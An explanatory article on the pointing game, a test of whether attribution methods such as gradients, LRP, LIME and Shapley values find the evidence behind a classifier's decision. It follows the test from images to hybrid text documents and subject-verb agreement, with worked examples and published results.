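# The pointing game for text: testing whether attribution methods find the right words

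## What attribution methods claim, and how the pointing game began with images

The pointing game is a test of attribution methods, which are procedures that give each word or pixel of an input a score for its contribution to a model's output. The tester chooses inputs in which one part, the marked evidence, counts as the correct place to point. If the word or pixel that the method scores highest in the whole input lies inside the marked evidence, the method gets a hit. Its pointing-game accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of cases. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the test for photographs. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) adapted it to text, mainly by joining fragments of documents with different labels.

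The many attribution methods each produce a tidy heat map for any input, but their maps often disagree. Knowing what the scores are supposed to mean helps clarify what a test could settle.

### From class scores to word scores

A text classifier sorts a piece of text into one of a fixed set of classes, for instance "positive" and "negative" for restaurant reviews. A neural classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, the word's embedding, combines the embeddings, and ends with one number per class, the class score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a text X and a class k,

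p(k | X) = exp s(k, X) / Σ exp s(j, X),

where s is the class score and the sum runs over all classes j.

Poerner and colleagues define an explanation method as a function φ(t, k, X) that takes a word position t, a class k and a text X, and returns a number. If φ(1, k, X) is larger than φ(2, k, X), the first word contributed more than the second to a decision for class k. The target class k need not be the class that the classifier chose. For example, the method can score how much each word of a review supports "negative" even when the classifier's output was "positive".

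An attribution method can explain either a class's score or its probability, and the two explanations may differ. A word that raises the positive and negative scores by the same amount contributes to the positive score but doesn't change the probability of "positive".

A toy classifier small enough to work out by hand can score the review "Great food but slow service". It represents each word by a single number, which is +3 for "great", −1 for "slow" and 0 for the other three. Its positive score is the sum of these numbers, capped at 1. Here the sum is 2, so the score is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the cap imitates an effect in real networks, where a little more or less evidence makes no difference once there is plenty.

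A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an input number changes slightly. Each word's embedding contains many numbers, so each word has many gradients, and the gradient norm is the length of the vector they form. In the toy case, the total is already above the cap, so a slight change has no effect on the score and every word gets 0. Without the cap, every word gets 1, including "but", because the classifier treats all positions alike. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, object that this kind of score measures a function's steepness, which is a weak proxy for the value one wants to explain. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) gives a real example with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For a simple recurrent network, the gradients put all the emphasis on the second clause. Yet the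 network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have determined the decision.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. Poerner and colleagues trace its use for text to *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil and others, 2014), which took the derivative with respect to the word itself and not only its embedding. The result can be negative, so a word can count against the target class. Without the cap, "great" gets 3 and "slow" gets −1, as one would hope, but with the cap every word gets 0 because the gradient is zero.

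Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline, for text usually an all-zero embedding, to the real input. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the toy case, the total rises from 0 to 2 and reaches the cap halfway, so the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest. "Great" gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 and "slow" gets −0.5. These add up to 1, which equals the difference between the review's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

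Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the class score to the words. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Apart from small corrections, the total stays the same from layer to layer. The toy classifier has only one step: "great" contributed 3 and "slow" contributed −1, for a total of 2, so LRP divides the score of 1 into 1.5 for "great" and −0.5 for "slow".

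Word removal is the most direct of these procedures. It deletes a word, or replaces it with a blank, and records how far the score falls. Without "great", the toy score drops from 1 to −1, so "great" gets 2. Without "slow", the total rises to 3, but the cap keeps the score at 1, so "slow" gets 0. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, also used removal to analyse errors. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance.

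*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which repeatedly deletes random sets of words from a text. It runs the classifier on each altered copy and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. If all four ways of keeping or dropping "great" and "slow" get equal weight, a linear model with an intercept gives the words scores of 1.5 and −0.5, respectively.

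Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. "Great" raises the toy score by 1 if it comes before "slow" and by 2 if it comes after, for an average of 1.5. "Slow" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the effects sum to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes the feature matter more. The number of orders grows so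 quickly with the length of the text that, in practice, SHAP methods approximate the values.

Attention weights are a different kind of score because they already exist inside the network, so reading them off takes no extra computation. Many text classifiers have a component that assigns the words positive weights summing to one and uses them to combine the words' representations. In a simple classifier these weights are the same for every target class, so they cannot be used to separate evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative". In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with word removal, and found that the weights often did not correlate with the gradients. They could also often find quite different weights that left the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these results do not show that attention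 is useless as explanation, and proposed tests for when it can be used as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the exchange.

On the toy review, integrated gradients, LRP, the simplified LIME and Shapley values agree exactly, but only because the classifier is very simple. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients and Shapley values differ on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, when the baseline is zero for both and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input, because that input limits the result at every point on the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the output evenly, because neither input raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

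In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists largely the same families of methods and notes that researchers have recently adapted them to decoder-only language models, which write text one token at a time.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Attribution methods can give different answers, and checking them against the truth requires deciding what makes an explanation good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has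 little to do with how the model arrived at it.

An explanation can also look absurd and still be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person asked to underline the important words would never have chosen "Posting", so an explanation without it would have looked more plausible while hiding the classifier's reliance on an irrelevant word.

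This is why nobody normally has a list of the truly important words to check an attribution method against. People cannot supply one. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations, and the words they underline reflect what they think the model should use. The model's decision process is not directly observable either, so, as Sun puts it, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Even full knowledge of the mechanism does not produce a unique list. Every step of the toy classifier is visible, yet "slow" gets 0 from word removal and −0.5 from Shapley values, and both scores are correct because the two methods measure different things.

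When an attribution looks wrong, it is also hard to identify the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or a side effect of altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

Jacovi and Goldberg criticize many papers for not clearly distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Their examples include Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper and the 2018 study by Poerner and colleagues that brought the pointing game to text. The second example is a little surprising, because Poerner and colleagues state that a good method should reflect what the classifier attends to, not what humans attend to. Their test may not measure that, though, since its design comes from a test with another purpose.

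### The original game

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how well different heat maps could locate a named object in a crowded photograph. They took convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, already trained on the large ImageNet collection. They then retrained only the output layer on the categories of two other collections, VOC07 and COCO.

1. Take a photograph in which annotators have marked the objects. The VOC07 test set has 4,952 images with boxes drawn round the objects; the COCO validation set has 40,137 images with outlines, in 80 categories.
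2. Give the attribution method the true label of a category present in the photograph as its target class. A picture with a dog and a bicycle yields two cases.
3. Compute the heat map for that class and find its single highest point.
4. Count a hit if the point lies on any marked object of the category, or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.
5. For each category, divide hits by hits plus misses. Then average over the categories.

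The averaging in the last step can change the score considerably. If a method gets 900 hits in 1,000 cases for people and 20 in 100 for toothbrushes, averaging the two categories gives 55%, while pooling all the cases gives 84%. *There and Back Again* (2020) follows the original in both the 15-pixel margin and the averaging, but *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes overall accuracy as hits divided by hits plus misses, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

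Zhang and colleagues added the margin for one method, class activation maps, which are only 7 pixels across on their shorter side and lose precision when enlarged to the size of the photograph. They also blurred the maps from three other methods, because those maps tended to be sparse and noisy, and the blur raised the methods' scores slightly. Such choices matter because the score depends only on each map's highest point. In the 2019 work on extremal perturbations, the maps were masks with every pixel either in or out, so they had no single highest point. The researchers had to sum masks of four sizes and blur the result to produce one.

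Zhang and colleagues proposed excitation backprop, which starts at the output unit for the target class and passes a probability down through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons below it in proportion to their activation times the connection weight, ignoring connections with negative weights. The contrastive version adds a second output unit with the signs of its weights reversed, a "non-elephant" to go with "elephant", and subtracts its map from the target's. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" still covers part of the zebra. The subtraction cancels much of what the two maps share, so the elephant stands out.

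The table gives percentage accuracies for GoogleNet, the network on which most methods did best. Gradient here means the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels, and deconvolution is a variant of backpropagation that discards negative signals.

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
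| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation maps | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row shows a baseline that ignores the photograph and always points at the centre. It scores 69.5% on VOC07, presumably because people put the thing they are photographing in the middle. The best method's 85.1% is less than 16 points higher, and LRP's 72.8% is only about 3 points higher. On CNN-S, an improved version of the older AlexNet network, LRP scored 68.1%, which is below the baseline. On COCO, the baseline falls to 27.7% because the scenes are more crowded and the objects are often small, and the best method's 53.8% is nearly double that.

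Zhang and colleagues included the "difficult" columns because a large, dominant object makes the game trivial. A case counts as difficult if the objects of the target category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The second condition tests whether a method responds to the target class, since a method that finds whatever stands out will score well when the image contains only one kind of object. On the difficult part of VOC07, the contrastive method's lead over the centre rule grows to almost 30 points, and its lead over the runner-up grows from about 4 points to about 10.

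### What the game rewards

A heat map can score a hit with one well-placed point even if it misses most of the object. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a second experiment, on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They cut each heat map off at a threshold, drew the tightest box around what remained, and counted an error unless the area it shared with the annotators' box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The contrastive method, which had the best score in every column of the table above, was wrong 57.0% of the time. Ordinary gradients were wrong 41.6% of the time, and the plain version of the contrastive method was wrong 38.7% of the time, the lowest error rate of all.

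Their explanation is that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. A cat's face may be enough to tell it from a dog, and a map that highlights only the face works well for pointing but poorly for drawing a box round the whole cat. So the ranking depends on the task, and the pointing game favours locating an object over covering all of it. Later tests weigh locating and covering differently because they score the share of attribution inside the marked evidence, not just the position of its peak.

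The game also does not measure whether the classifier was right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage, because the method receives the true label and the comparison concerns only where the maps point. This is reasonable for finding objects but awkward for explaining a classifier, because the network may have given the true label a very low score. In that case, the method is tested on finding evidence for a decision that the network never made.

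The pointing game compares a heat map with marks that people made. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which still uses the game to rank methods for vision models, therefore presents it as a measure of plausibility. That seems right for the image version, because the annotators marked where the objects are and nobody checked that the network used those pixels.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' examples show why this matters. In one, which they list as a failure, the map for a sink highlights the faucet. They explain that faucets and sinks usually appear together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the wrong one; the same happens with skis and ski poles. In the other, a network trained on tagged web images produces a map for "father" that concentrates mostly on the child. They interpret this map as a sign that the network's notion of a father is tied to the presence of a child, rather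 than as a mistake. The sink map could be interpreted the same way. If the network learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, a map that highlights the faucet is a faithful explanation, but it still counts as a miss in the pointing game.

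## Building a hybrid-document test for a text classifier

The image version of the pointing game needs people to draw boxes or outlines around objects. Poerner and colleagues replaced the drawings with labels that many text collections already have. A restaurant review comes with a star rating, and a post to an online discussion group comes with the name of the group. They cut the documents into sentences and joined sentences from different documents into a new text, the hybrid document. The tester knows which document each word came from, so the sentences from documents whose label matches the classifier's output can serve as the marked evidence.

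### The procedure

Poerner and colleagues ran the test on two collections. The first was Yelp reviews from Pennsylvania. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews. The second was 20 Newsgroups, which contains 18,846 posts from twenty discussion groups on subjects such as medicine, electronics and Middle East politics. They trained five networks on each collection. Two were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a memory as they go. One was a convolutional network, which applies learned pattern detectors to short windows of words. The other two combined both designs.

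1. Train the classifier on ordinary, whole documents. The five networks classified 95.4 to 96.5% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, and 70.5 to 73.5% of the newsgroup test posts.
2. Split the test documents into sentences, shuffle all the sentences together and join them ten at a time. Each sentence goes into one hybrid only.
3. Give every word the label of the document it came from.
4. Run the classifier on the hybrid and record the class it predicts.
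5. Discard the hybrid if none of its words carries the predicted label, since no attribution method could then score a hit. This removed under 0.1% of the Yelp hybrids and between 14 and 20% of the newsgroup hybrids, depending on the network.
6. Apply the attribution method, with the predicted class as its target class.
7. Count a hit if the highest-scoring word comes from a document with the predicted label. Otherwise count a miss.

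This left each network with about 7,550 Yelp hybrids and between 3,022 and 3,230 newsgroup hybrids. Only these count towards pointing-game accuracy. The classifier never trains on hybrids, so the test works on a finished model.

Poerner and colleagues write the rule for a hit as

hit(φ, X) = I[ y(X, rmax(X, φ)) = f(X) ].

X is the hybrid document, and f(X) is the class the classifier predicts for it. The attribution method φ gives each word position a score for that class, and rmax(X, φ) is the position with the highest score. For any position t, y(X, t) is the label of the document that the word at t came from. The function I[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The tester finds the highest-scoring word and checks whether the label of its source document matches the predicted class.

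The formula assumes a single top word, but some methods can produce ties. In the earlier toy classifier, for example, every word had a gradient of zero once the total passed the cap. A tester then needs an extra rule, such as choosing among the tied words at random. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, had a similar problem when they rebuilt the test for detectors of machine-written text. One of their methods, Anchor, explains a prediction with an if-then rule about a set of words and doesn't rank the words in the set, so they gave it a fractional hit equal to the proportion of those words that came from documents with the predicted label.

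### A worked example

Suppose we combine one sentence from each of four restaurant reviews into the hybrid "The soup was delicious. We waited an hour. I had the noodles. Our waiter was rude." The first and third sentences come from positive reviews, and the second and fourth from negative ones. The classifier labels the hybrid "negative". Two attribution methods then score how much each word contributed to that label. The following made-up scores are listed in word order.

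| Sentence | Label of source | Gradient times input | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was delicious | positive | 0.0, −0.1, 0.1, −1.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 1.8 |
| We waited an hour | negative | 0.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.7 |
| I had the noodles | positive | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Our waiter was rude | negative | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 1.6 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 1.5 |

Gradient times input gives its highest score, 1.6, to "rude" at position 16. That word comes from a negative review, so y(X, 16) = negative. The prediction f(X) is also negative, so the method gets a hit. The gradient norm gives its highest score, 1.8, to "delicious" at position 4. Since y(X, 4) = positive, this is a miss. "Delicious" has a large effect on the classifier, but it pulls the output away from "negative". A norm is never below zero, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

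If the classifier had predicted "positive", the other two sentences would have been the marked evidence. The gradient norm of the class probability would have been the same, because two probabilities that add up to one have gradients that differ only in sign. "Delicious" would still have ranked first, but it would have counted as a hit. A method that produces the same map for every target class can therefore score hits on some hybrids, but it will miss on others where the most influential word counts against the prediction.

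The third sentence contains no opinion, but its words are labelled "positive" because the rest of the review was favourable. If the classifier had output "positive", a method that ranked "noodles" highest would have scored a hit. With the actual output, a method that ranked "an" highest would also have scored a hit, because "an" is in the sentence about waiting an hour.

Poerner and colleagues give a real example that works the same way with more classes. One of their networks assigned a newsgroup hybrid to the group on Middle East politics. The hybrid included a complaint about "the whole denominational mindset", a remark about "quality" cars and a sentence about Armenians shooting. The gradient norm ranked "denominational" highest, which was a miss. LIMSSE, their variant of LIME that samples short runs of consecutive words instead of random sets of words, ranked a word from the Middle East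 group's fragment highest.

### What changed from images

In a photograph, the marked evidence is an object, such as a dog, and a point well away from it is a miss. In a hybrid document, the evidence is every token in every matching sentence, including articles and punctuation. This makes lucky hits more likely, but it also means nobody has to decide in advance which words matter. The word "Posting", which Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used to recognise atheist posts, would count as correct if it appeared in a fragment of an atheist post, even though no annotator would have marked it.

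The target class also differs from the image game, where it was the true label of an object in the photograph. A hybrid has only the labels of its fragments, so Poerner and colleagues use the class that the classifier predicts. Every explanation in the test therefore concerns a decision the classifier made. The drawback is that the marked evidence depends on the classifier. If two networks predict different classes for the soup-and-noodles hybrid, the correct answers for that text differ too. Comparing two attribution methods on one network is straightforward because both are tested on the same targets, but comparing one method across two networks is harder because the networks may differ in which hybrids remain in the test and how much marked evidence those contain.

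Finally, the test by Poerner and colleagues doesn't require anyone to mark words. It needs only a labelled collection and a program that splits text into sentences. They point out that the cost of human labour limits the size and subjects of hand-marked collections. People did supply the labels by choosing a star rating or a newsgroup, but they were labelling whole documents, and for other reasons. The test therefore relies on an assumption about how a document's label relates to the words inside it.

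### The assumption and the tasks it suits

Poerner and colleagues assume that, on average, the words most relevant to a class lie in fragments from documents with that label. If a network assigns a hybrid to the medical newsgroup, the words responsible should usually be in the sentences from medical posts, not in those about motorcycles. The assumption allows for exceptions, such as a complaint in a favourable review, and it needs a separate check for each classifier.

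Schoenegger and colleagues make the same assumption and call it reasonable, especially for classifiers with accuracy far above chance. A classifier that performs well on ordinary documents must have learned some connection between words and labels. By that reasoning, the assumption is better supported for their detectors with 99% and 92% accuracy than for the one with 74%.

The assumption also holds only if the evidence remains usable after the text is cut up. Poerner and colleagues therefore restrict the test to what they call small context tasks, such as topic classification and sentiment analysis, which a classifier can solve by finding short, self-contained indicators and weighing them against each other. A convolutional network with pooling illustrates the idea. It slides detectors over the text, five words at a time in the paper's experiments, and keeps only each detector's strongest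 response, wherever it occurred. Such a network should do well on these tasks, and moving a sentence to another document leaves most of its five-word windows intact.

In other tasks, the evidence for a label can span several sentences. A review might begin "I expected to hate this place. I was wrong." The second sentence reverses the first, but a hybrid would almost certainly separate them. "I expected to hate this place" would then be a negative-sounding sentence with a positive label, and "I was wrong" would have no sentiment to reverse. A few such cases in a large collection do little harm. But if the whole task depended on relations between sentences, such as deciding whether the end of a statement contradicts its beginning, no fragment would contain the evidence for its label, and the test would have no correct answer.

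### Choosing the fragments

Combining ten single sentences is one of many ways to build a hybrid document, and the choice affects how hard the test is and what a hit means.

Using more fragments makes each one a smaller part of the text, so a random word is less likely to be right if there are many classes. The classifier's decision also becomes less clear, because the text contains evidence for several classes besides the predicted one. Two fragments of equal length from different classes give a clearer decision, but a random word is right half the time. Schoenegger and colleagues matched the number of sentences in each hybrid to the average for their original documents, which at least keeps the hybrids about as long as the classifier's usual input.

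The number of classes strongly affects how many hybrids the discard rule removes. Suppose twenty classes supply equally many sentences. A particular class is then missing from ten randomly chosen sentences with probability (19/20)¹⁰, or about 60%, so a classifier that guessed at random would lose that share of its hybrids. The networks of Poerner and colleagues lost 14 to 20%, so their predictions depended on which sentences were present. With two equally common classes, all ten sentences share a label only about 0.2% of the time, and even then the hybrid is discarded only if the classifier predicts the other class.

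The rule doesn't remove hybrids in which every fragment has the predicted label, and any method scores a hit on these. They are rare with ten sentences and two balanced classes, but one hybrid in eight has a single label with four sentences, and one in two with two sentences. The proportion rises if one class is more common. For short hybrids, it is therefore better to choose the labels deliberately than to leave them to chance. In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) did this for a related test, taking half the sentences of each text from the target class and half from other classes, then putting them in random order.

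Sentences also vary in length. If one fragment has thirty words and another has three, a random word is ten times as likely to fall in the longer one, and whether that helps depends on its label. Very short fragments may contain no evidence. One newsgroup hybrid from Poerner and colleagues includes "Fair enough." and "Interplanetary.", along with part of an address in Dortmund. Longer fragments, such as paragraphs, are more likely to contain something typical of their class, but they are also easier to hit by chance and more likely to include remarks that go against the label. A sentence is also much shorter than the reviews and posts on which those networks trained. Mariotti and colleagues had a closer match in one of their datasets, which consists of excerpts from film reviews averaging about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a classifier trained on it has learned to classify texts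 about as long as the fragments.

The order of the fragments matters for the same reason that the centre of the photograph did in the image game. If the matching fragment always came first, a method that favoured opening words would score well without revealing anything about the classifier. Shuffling the fragments prevents this. If a classifier gives more weight to the beginning or end of a text, shuffling spreads that effect over all the labels but does not remove it. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) controlled for both length and position in a later variant, the sequence pointing game, by cutting all segments to a fixed length and randomising their order.

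### How discarding changes the sample

The pointing game must discard any hybrid with no matching word, because no word in it could count as correct. But the discarded hybrids are not a random sample. If a network assigns a text to the motorcycle group when no sentence came from there, some words must have caused the error, and a developer would probably want an explanation of it. In the newsgroup test, the pointing game discards up to a fifth of the hybrids this way, so its accuracy describes only the rest.

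Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019) filtered more strictly in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, which applied the idea to a system that answers questions from a set of facts. They added facts borrowed from another question and tested whether the attribution methods gave the highest score to one of the original facts. If the system could find the right answer from the borrowed facts alone, they drew a new set. They also kept only the questions that the system answered correctly with the mixed facts, which left 2,661 of 9,309 (29%). These questions make a cleaner test because the system presumably used one of the original facts to answer them. However, they are also likely to be the easier questions, and the result doesn't show how well the methods explain wrong answers.

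A tester can also filter the fragments before joining them. Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly on their own. They reason that the classifier must have found some evidence for the label in these sentences, whereas a misclassified sentence may contain evidence for another class. Wang and colleagues also required a confidence of at least 75%. Such filters make the fragments' labels more trustworthy, which the rule of Poerner and colleagues does not do. Their newsgroup networks misclassified more than a quarter of the whole test posts, so they would probably also have assigned some of the single sentences in the hybrids to the wrong group. The drawback of filtering is again a sample of clear cases. Filtering also guarantees only that the classifier labels each fragment correctly in isolation, and the classifier may behave differently on the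 joined text.

Filtering texts by a classifier's predictions also selects different texts for different classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary language models with versions they had modified to be easier to explain. They selected texts using the ordinary models' predictions and gave the same texts to the modified versions, so that differences in score could not come from differences in the sample.

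### Grammatical sentences in an incoherent text

The main automatic alternative is word deletion, which removes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. Poerner and colleagues object that this produces ungrammatical input, which may create artefacts. For example, deleting "delicious" from "The soup was delicious" leaves "The soup was". If the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the loss of a positive word or the broken sentence, and the test cannot show which. A hybrid document avoids this problem because it leaves every sentence unaltered.

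The argument is especially strong for detectors of machine-written text. Schoenegger and colleagues note that accidentally omitted words might be a useful sign of a human writer. Deleting words could then change a detector's output because words are missing, regardless of which ones.

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of hybrids, which is that the sentences are intact but the document makes no sense. One of their Yelp hybrids moves from "All three were outstanding!" to a message that somebody's boyfriend left, then to staff on their lunch break and the tenderness of a pork shoulder. The classifiers were not trained on such texts and may behave differently on them than on real reviews. If so, an attribution method could explain the hybrids well and ordinary documents badly, or the reverse.

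The effect of joining sentences from different documents probably depends on the classifier. A convolutional network with five-word windows processes unusual word combinations only at the joins. In a 150-word text of ten sentences, four windows cross each of the nine joins, for a total of 36 out of 146 windows. A recurrent network carries its memory forward from one sentence to the next, so it processes everything after the first join in an unfamiliar context. If a model accepts several texts at once, the test builder can at least mark the boundaries between sentences. Mariotti and colleagues put a separator marker between sentences, because many pretrained language models use one, and left the markers out of the scoring.

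Incoherence causes the most trouble when it is evidence for a class. Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words at random made a text look more human-written to their detectors, probably because it became less coherent. Shuffling sentences also makes a text less coherent. If that pushes a detector towards "human", the evidence lies in the jumps between sentences rather than in any single sentence, so the label of the top word is a poor test of whether the explanation is faithful.

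The test itself deletes nothing, but word removal and LIME delete words to calculate their scores. The classifier then has to process incomplete sentences inside an already incoherent hybrid. Gradient times input and LRP need only the hybrid itself. A low test score for a deletion-based method may therefore partly reflect how the classifier reacts to damaged text.

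## Choosing other targets: grammar, human marks and supporting facts

Hybrid documents are the wrong test when a decision depends on how distant words relate to each other. Poerner and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the next verb will be singular or plural. After "the children in the green house said that the big telescope", the verb's subject is "telescope", so the verb is singular. After "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", the subject is "children", so the verb is plural. The two texts share their first six words and their last three, so a network has to use the whole sentence. The tester can still check whether the top word falls inside the marked evidence, but needs another way to mark that evidence.

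### Finding the subject of a verb

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, so the evidence for the verb's number should be in the subject. Poerner and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg had collected in 2016, gave a network all the words before a verb, and had it predict whether the verb was singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues had already shown that a recurrent network can get this right more than 99% of the time. Parsing software can find the subjects, so the test needs no annotators. It also uses the original sentences unaltered.

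There are two rules for a hit. Under the subject rule, the top word must be the subject:

hit_target(φ, X) = I[ rmax(X, φ) = target(X) ].

Here target(X) is the position of the subject, and the other symbols mean the same as in the hybrid test. This rule applies only when the network predicted the correct number, since a network that got it wrong may not have relied on the subject.

Under the number rule, the top word can be any noun with the predicted number:

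hit_feat(φ, X) = I[ feat(X, rmax(X, φ)) = f(X) ].

The function feat returns "singular" or "plural" for nouns and present-tense verbs (so an earlier "are" would count as plural) and "not applicable" for most other words. The rule also works for wrong predictions. If a network predicts a singular verb after "the keys to the cabinet", "cabinet" probably caused the error, and a method that ranks "cabinet" first gets a hit.

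One of the paper's examples is "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]". The network receives everything except the bracketed verb and predicts "singular". The subject is "link", so a method that ranks "link" first scores a hit under both rules. A method that ranks "editor" first scores a hit under the number rule, because "editor" is a singular noun, but a miss under the subject rule. A method that ranks "above" first misses under both.

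The miss for "editor" is more likely an error of the attribution method than a faithful explanation of the network's prediction. The method was a version of LIMSSE, whose samples are at most six words long, and a sample that contains "editor" but not "link" also looks singular. Poerner and colleagues therefore expect LIMSSE to be unsuitable for tasks in which related words can be further apart than the length of its samples. Ranking "editor" first could still be faithful, because both nouns are singular and a network that simply copied the number of the nearest noun would also have predicted "singular".

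A second example, "few if any events in history [are]", shows a weakness in both rules. The network correctly predicts "plural", and the subject is "events". A method that ranks "history" first rightly scores a miss, because "history" is a singular noun. But a method that ranks "few" first also scores a miss under both rules, because "few" is neither the subject nor a noun. "Few" almost always comes before a plural, so a network could reasonably rely on it.

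Poerner and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. They advise readers to treat the absolute accuracies with caution but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is true if the exceptions lower every method's accuracy by about the same amount. But if the network does use "few", the exceptions lower the accuracy of methods that detect this, and not of methods that favour nouns regardless of what the network does.

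### The agreement test on newer models

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, ran the agreement test on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. All three are transformers, the networks behind current language models, and pass information between words through many layers of attention. BERT predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 predict a word from only the text before it.

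Such models score every word in their vocabulary rather than choosing between "singular" and "plural" classes, so the researchers explained the difference between the scores for the two forms of the verb, such as "encourages" and "encourage".

They also chose sentences that largely avoid the problem with "editor". Each of the roughly 29,000 sentences has between one and four nouns between the subject and the verb, all with the opposite number to the subject. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would get these sentences wrong. The researchers scored only the sentences the model got right, so there is better reason to think it used the subject.

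Their rule, "Pointing Game top-k", is more lenient than the original. With k = 2, a method gets a hit if either of its two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject. The table gives the percentage of hits for the smaller model of each family. ALTI-Logit splits the model's final score into contributions from its layers and traces the attention part back to the input. AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

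| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The ranking of methods depends on the model. ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 but well behind AttnLRP on Llama 3. The plain gradient ties for first place on BERT but is barely better than random on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the model families have mostly similar components. Gradient times input does slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2, although on the recurrent networks of 2018 its top word was the subject in 56 to 81% of cases. Anyone choosing a method for a particular model should therefore run the test on that model.

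Random scores do much better on GPT-2 and Llama 3 than on BERT, mainly because the inputs are shorter. GPT-2 and Llama 3 get only the words before the verb, which average 11 tokens, while BERT gets the whole sentence, which averages 30.

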